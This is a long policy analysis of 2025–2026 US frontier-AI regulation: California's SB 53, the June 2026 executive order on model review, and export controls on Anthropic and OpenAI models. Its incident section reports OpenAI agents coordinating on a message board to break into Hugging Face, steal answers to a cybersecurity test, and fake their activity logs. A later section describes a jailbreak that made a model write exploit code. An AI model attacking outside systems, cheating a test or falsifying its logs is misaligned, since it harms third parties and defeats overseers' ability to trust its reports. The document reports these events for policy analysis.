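Analysts also disagree about whether California can detect violations. In a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues write that the law lets government bodies verify what companies say about risks. Yet Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic check, so the state must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The second account fits the law better as it now stands. Ziosi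 and colleagues themselves recommend stronger arrangements for evaluating models and for getting enough information about serious incidents to the government. They add that officials still face several choices, including how much detail to demand in frameworks and how to sort incident reports. One of the study's writers has since moved to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and another, Cuéllar, to Anthropic, which the law regulates.

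The first prominent allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that this rating called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such ambiguity protects a company when the law enforces the company's own framework.

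Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at an August hearing of the committee she chairs that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public may learn more in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must begin publishing anonymized annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports.

### The incident that the law missed

SB 53 faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Around 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave each other notes, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report.

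All three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. Three of the four types require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers deception by a model, but only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The model deceived its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring.
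2. It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. The incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure about the first condition because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to show. The second condition was probably met too, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a sealed environment, not inviting them to attack a real company. The third is the hardest to prove because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

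The July 2025 bill did not include that third condition. It also did not require a loss of control to cause death or injury, since financial or property damage was enough. Under the July text, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack, so the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents seem to have removed that obligation. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would also have covered the incident. This is plausible, since that bill made some autonomous behaviour and failures of safety controls reportable if they increased the risk of critical harm.

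OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and let METR and Redwood investigate. It had noticed irregular activity in May, but it limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. An auditor with legal powers could have asked when OpenAI knew about the problem and why testing continued.

Officials can still use other laws. Bonta opened an investigation, and Alabama, which has no law like SB 53, opened one under its consumer protection law. A group of states had already demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). These other laws let states investigate a company after an incident but do not give them regular information about models still in development.

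OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November Newsom's administration published recommendations that would bring back much of SB 1047 and go beyond it. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need a tested way to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. Four outside experts advised on the proposals, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The legislature would have to turn the proposals into law.

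### The fight over federal override

While states were writing these laws, Congress considered stopping them. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order on 11 December, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration judged too burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

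The order does not cancel any state law. The Justice Department can defeat one only by persuading a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models. The threat to funding may have more effect, because a state can lose money, or fear losing it, without a court ruling on its AI law.

Supporters of a single national rule point out that developers sell the same model across the country, so a strict rule in one large state can affect people who cannot vote there. Fifty different sets of tests would also cost small developers more, relative to their size, than large ones. Representative Ro Khanna, who signed the letter against SB 1047, still says that the federal government is the right regulator. The federal government also has classified information and specialist testers that states lack. Arnold and Llerena,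 who want stronger reporting laws, accept that states often lack the expertise to deal with national security threats.

State officials reply that Congress has had years to act. Bonta cites Congress's failure to agree on data protection as a reason not to give it sole authority. Pritzker, quoted by Capitol News Illinois, says many in Washington are "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. If Congress removed state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer have to publish frameworks or report incidents in the three states, and the federal agreements with CAISI are voluntary.

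The three existing laws give little support to the complaint about conflicting rules. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice. A company may have to meet different reporting deadlines and pay for the Illinois audit, but it can use much of the same paperwork in all three states. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict. The complaint would be stronger if California adopted its own testing standards and limits on AI research, and other states chose different ones.

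Some federal bills would set minimum requirements and let states go further. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead block state laws on the development of AI models for three years while creating a federal framework, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Whether the framework is worth the loss of state laws depends on what it requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that even SB 53 would be too weak as a national standard, and quotes Newsom's own view that it "does a little, not enough". If Congress copied SB 53 and barred stronger state laws, Illinois's audit requirement would end before the first audit took place.

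## The US executive order of June 2026 and the draft it replaced

While Congress argued over whether to override state AI laws, the White House reversed course and began planning its own testing scheme. President Trump had revoked the previous administration's AI order on his first day in office, and weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models early, twelve days after he cancelled the signing of a nearly identical text.

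### Mythos and the April meetings

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

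The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" that reporters were repeating uncritically. Anthropic also needed political support in Washington, because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But officials did not have to take the company's word about the danger, because that same month Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks on a company network.

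About a week before the announcement, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and two security firms, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relied on a CNBC report. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Elon Musk was also on the call and that Vance's concern came from a White House briefing on Mythos. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

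Ten days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Anthropic and the White House both called the meeting productive. In Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), one unnamed official complained that the company was using Mythos to win sympathy in the government, while another said every department except the Pentagon wanted to use its models.

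Mythos sped up the policy, but work on it may have begun earlier. The White House cyber office was already writing a framework for testing AI models that governments use, according to one source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

### Drafting behind closed doors

The Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, opened talks with the large developers in late April. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on the draft's wording and said what they would not accept. The office's lawyer first asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements. Politico's source also said that the draft skipped the customary review by other agencies.

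At that stage officials were considering stronger measures than they later drafted. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the options included a formal government review of all new models, though some officials wanted the government to have early access but no power to block a release. Fortune (2026) reported that on 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that models should reach the public only after they had "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Wiles said the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026).

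Bessent took an unusually large part in the drafting for a Treasury secretary. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and other critical infrastructure, and that the two disagreed over their responsibilities. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did little, partly because he already had early access to models through CAISI. The Pentagon's leaders wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos but also stayed in the background.

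Most companies learned the details very late. *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry officials began receiving them on the evening of 19 May. The next day, according to the Italian news site Startmag, executives read a paper copy of the draft at two sessions in the office building beside the White House and appeared to agree with it. The White House invited the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of 21 May.

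*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cites three people who said that industry officials wanted to cut the review period from 90 days to 14. One of the three people said that the officials also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The version that companies heard about on 19 May already partly met this second request, because it gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say on which models to cover.

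### The cancelled signing

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it." He added that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Most behind-the-scenes accounts focus on David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI chief until March and still advised the president. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that three officials had briefed Sacks on the draft and that he at first indicated he could accept it. On the night of 20 May he began warning that later administrations could make the voluntary system compulsory. The next morning he called Trump without telling White House staff. He argued that companies were already cooperating, and that pre-release reviews would slow them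 down and help China.

Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. Musk denied responsibility, and Meta also issued a denial, The Jakarta Post (2026) reported.

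| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Trump disliked parts of the order and feared losing ground to China | His own public statement |
| The draft offered up to 90 days of access and disclaimed licensing | The leaked text |
| Sacks telephoned Trump that morning and changed his mind | Unnamed officials, in several outlets |
| Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump | Unnamed sources |
| Musk and Zuckerberg persuaded the White House to cancel | Unnamed sources; Musk and Meta issued denials |
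| Companies asked for 14 days instead of 90 | Three unnamed people |
| Several chief executives could not attend, which contributed to the delay | Four unnamed people |
| The draft skipped review by other agencies | One unnamed source |

The account of Sacks's call is fairly convincing, because several news organisations reported it and Trump made the same argument about China in public. But some of the sources were White House staff whom Sacks had embarrassed, and they may have exaggerated his influence over a president who, one person told Axios, "just hates regulation". The claims about Musk and Zuckerberg are weaker, because even if both men spoke to Trump, nobody has shown that either changed Trump's mind.

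Other developers wanted the order. OpenAI supported its general outline, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had said publicly the week before that the company believed in working with the government on safety. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic also favoured the order. Both companies already let CAISI test their models, so a formal process would have required less change from them than from rivals with less experience of testing.

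Trump also faced pressure from his own supporters to go further. Days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to make testing of the most advanced models compulsory, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, thought the cancelled draft was about as mild as a federal measure could be. They warned that without it, officials would still get access to models, but through private arrangements with no settled rules.

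### Twelve days to a signature

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross set out to rescue the order. Executives at several of the largest developers helped by telling officials that the White House could not put off a decision forever while models kept improving, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Aides worked through the weekend and met at the White House on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept 30 days and approved the order that night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and he signed it that day without a ceremony. Anthropic publicly welcomed it as "an important step".

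### What section 3 provides

Most of Executive Order 14409 is about strengthening federal agencies' own computer systems. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 covers the review of frontier models. The official text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

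Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to create a test and design a voluntary framework with developers.

The agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its model scored. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

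The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War. None of them has a veto. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, helps to design the process, but the director does not have to consult it about the determination. The order does not mention CAISI, although the centre had tested more models than any other American agency was known to have tested. According to one source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), the White House had told CAISI to take down an announcement of its new testing agreements.

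Designation has no automatic consequences. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and then choose whether to provide access. Before the signing, Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that the draft did not settle what officials should do about a model they found dangerous. The signed order does not settle this either.

Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days is still within the scheme.

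The government's 30-day window comes before a developer gives a model to organisations such as banks and utilities, as the Congressional Research Service correctly described. Many news reports, including WIRED's account and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), said that the 30 days came before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 15 November. The window could open on 1 September and would close on 1 October, so officials could first see the model 75 days before the public does.

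Mythos shows why the wording matters. Anthropic's partners had used the model for several weeks by 7 April, and the company had no plans for a general release. An access period tied to public release would never have begun for Mythos, the model that prompted the order. Under the actual text, officials could have had access before any partner did. The text is less clear about a developer that releases a model directly to the public, since there is then no partner release to count back from.

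Developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select" the trusted partners that get early access. The order does not specify who prevails if they disagree, but the scheme is voluntary, so a developer can presumably ignore an official's choice. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw a danger of favouritism. A bank or software company on the list can repair its systems weeks before a competitor that officials left off it. Outsiders also cannot examine the classified test that determines which models go through this process.

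Nothing in section 3 of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system. That overstates the clause, which only prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority for licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, a president could sign a different order, and agencies keep any powers they have under existing statutes, such as export control laws.

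### The two texts compared

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full leaked May draft. A line-by-line comparison with the signed order shows two substantive changes. The other changes correct a numbering error or tidy agency names.

| Subject | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
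| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Participation | Voluntary | Same |
| Who decides which models are covered | NSA director | Same |
| Clause on licensing | Included | Same, word for word |
| Treasury-led clearinghouse | Included | Same |

The second change is minor. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so its director already answered to the secretary. Lutnick gained a formal place in the discussions but no vote on which models are covered.

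The comparison also casts doubt on some of the credit given to Sacks. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that he had secured the 30-day window and a voluntary framework limited to advanced models, and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause on licensing. But the draft that Trump refused to sign already contained all of these except the shorter window, so the others were not concessions made to revive the order. Sacks may have won those points earlier, or defended them in the final talks against officials who wanted compulsory review.

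Observers disagreed about how much the industry had gained. CSIS, a Washington research institute, took the delay and the softer text as further evidence that technology executives could hold up or approve White House policy, in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the result only "a minor win" for the industry in the firm's note *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) described the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft.

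Cooksey's view fits the document better. Companies that wanted 14 days got about four-fifths of the reduction they had asked for, but the new figure is only a maximum in a voluntary scheme. A company that disliked 90 days could have offered 14 under the May draft, and one that wants to give the government 90 days can still do so by private agreement. The main practical effect is that officials will find it harder to ask for three months now that the president has endorsed one month.

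The industry's larger gain was probably the earlier shift towards voluntary review, which came between Hassett's comparison with medicines on 6 May and the draft two weeks later. Companies were commenting on the text at the time, but lobbying is not the only possible explanation. Compulsory review would have needed a statute behind it, as the Biden administration's reporting duty did, and some officials had preferred voluntary access from the beginning. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order, which other technology executives reportedly opposed.

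The cancellation better supports the other reading. A few people who could phone the president directly were able to stop an order that his staff had negotiated for weeks, even if the delay lasted only twelve days and changed one important number.

### Thirty days or ninety

Developers release models often, so a long review creates a queue. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. The average number of models under review at once is the number submitted per day multiplied by the number of days each review lasts. The table applies this formula to Chilson's figure. It also compares each review window with six months, the time Sacks expected Chinese and other developers to take to match the new cyber abilities, according to Tech Policy Press.

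| Length of review | Models under review at once | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6 | 49% |
| 30 days | 2 | 16% |
| 14 days | About 1 | 8% |

Both columns show the worst case. Only some of those six models would cross the classified threshold, and the last column assumes that the developer would otherwise have released the model on the first day of the review. The developer could use much of that time for its own tests and safeguards. Still, six simultaneous reviews would strain agencies that were short of specialists. The order provides no new money and directs officials to expand hiring through the government's Tech Force, a recruitment programme that had brought in only 10 people by late May, according to Defense One (2026).

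Several AI executives told WIRED that they might not be ready to share a model with the government 90 days before release. A model at that stage may still be in training, so the government could spend weeks testing a version that differs from the one users receive. An industry source also raised a concern with Axios that developers might have to keep a model from allied governments while American officials had it. If Britain's testers count as "other trusted partners", the American window could delay their work by 90 days.

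Thirty days is generous by recent standards for testing alone. UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and it plans to spend several weeks on a full investigation of a large jump in ability. A month would usually be enough for such an investigation if the tests already exist.

Fixing the flaws a model finds takes much longer. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its partners had been using the model for weeks, yet many of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unfixed. For those, Anthropic published only coded fingerprints, so that it could later prove what it had found without telling attackers where to look. It promised a public report within 90 days and expected the work to continue for many months. After a software maker writes a fix, a hospital or small utility still has to install it.

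This is the best argument for more time, but it does not support a longer window like the one in the May draft. Only the government and the developer have access to the model during that window. The companies that maintain the software are among the trusted partners, who have to wait until it closes. A 90-day window could therefore have delayed many repairs by two months more than a 30-day one, unless officials passed on what they found straight away. Defenders would gain more from a short government review followed by a guaranteed period for partners to patch their systems before the public release. Section 3 sets no minimum for that second period, so a developer could take part in the full 30-day review, give the model to its partners and release it to the public the next day.

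## How the US government restricted two releases in June 2026

The executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to show the government their most capable models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both from all users. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that agencies were still designing the order's review process during the first case. They were still designing it during the second, so officials acted outside it in both cases.

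### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the launch several times and they had not objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Another told Reuters that the government had approved it.

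Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they told him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but also said that the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models worried him, according to Fortune (2026).

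At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

Officials gave two reasons. In the letter, they cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In conversation, they told Anthropic that they were acting on the jailbreak. The reasons are compatible, since foreign spies could use a jailbreak too, but officials did not explain the connection in the letter. Some news reports said that officials feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos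 this way, but this claim rests on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

David Sacks, the president's adviser, published the administration's account on 13 June. He said officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source on Anthropic's side told Axios the company had immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it, but officials held to their demand. Both accounts could be broadly true if officials wanted the model withdrawn at once and Anthropic wanted to see the evidence first.

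### How strong the evidence was

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if every developer had to recall a model over such a finding.

Anthropic later repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone from this technique, because attackers could get the same help from models still on sale.

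These results come from a company defending its product, but the government did not reply in detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

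The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious this jailbreak was. Officials had a better argument about future jailbreaks, because Anthropic itself expected someone eventually to find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The model behind Fable was also better at hacking than its rivals. But both points were equally true on 9 June, when the government let the launch go ahead.

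More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restriction. Others thought Anthropic had brought the restriction on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus said the company had supplied the government's legal argument by describing its own product as a weapon (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

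### How the restriction ended

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned first because its users were known organisations. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed access for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed off the market, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

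Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

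The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

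### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had begun discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration before Anthropic withdrew its models. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

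The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers first needed government clearance. The difference matters because a company that only shares a list can ignore an official's objection to a name on it.

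Officials did not publish evidence about GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's results partly support the comparison with Mythos. On one test of exploiting software flaws, Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated the model below "Critical", the level it later assigned to GPT-6.2 Astra.

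OpenAI accepted the request as the quickest route to a wide release, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. Axios published *Scoop* (2026) the next day, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

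A White House official disputed the words "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 13-day delay made the model safer.

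### How export law reached a model on a server

Export law seems an odd way to control a chatbot that never leaves its owner's data centres. The Commerce Department's reasoning has four steps:

1. **The law covers technology as well as goods.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something.
2. **An export can happen inside the United States.** If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, the rules treat this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call it a "deemed export".
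3. **The department can notify one company privately.** BIS sends an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public comment.
4. **The company must stop until it has a licence.** Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying.

The department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

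The order barred foreigners from using Fable even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used its models, so it withdrew access for everyone. With more notice, it might have asked users for identity documents, but the order took effect immediately.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities were public evidence of a risk from foreign intelligence services. But the law firm found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country, including Canadians and Britons.

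The hardest question is whether using a model counts as receiving its technology. A user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export law, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

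The government could answer in two ways. The first is that access does give away some of the technology, through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rules expressly exclude finished programs.

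*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the second argument, that a model's explanation of how to attack a computer system may itself be controlled technology. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all use only if Anthropic's filters cannot reliably stop those answers. The legal question therefore depends on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak. The letter also named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

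Nearly everyone the order affected was an ordinary user, and the department's authority is weakest over ordinary users. That authority is strongest over the model weights, and therefore over Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them.

### What a court or Congress can do

Because most export decisions are exempt from the usual court review, a company generally cannot ask a judge to strike one down as arbitrary. It can still argue that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, though judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

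Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export act, and also relied on the protection for "informational materials" in a separate law on economic emergencies. The government lifted the order a week later, which probably left the judge with little to block. By then Anthropic had lost 18 days of sales, so even an order with a weak legal basis can work if it ends before a court rules on it.

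Four members of the House, two from each party, also questioned the process in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public as the act requires before identifying an emerging technology, and whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler told the House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off that export licences do. The department could therefore act in a day, and nobody outside it had to check whether Amazon's report justified a worldwide ban.

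### Other powers the government could use

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demanding information from companies; putting defence orders first | Congress designed it to get things produced, not to keep them off the market |
| Emergency sanctions | Blocking dealings with foreigners, including some cloud services | Congress protected "informational materials" |
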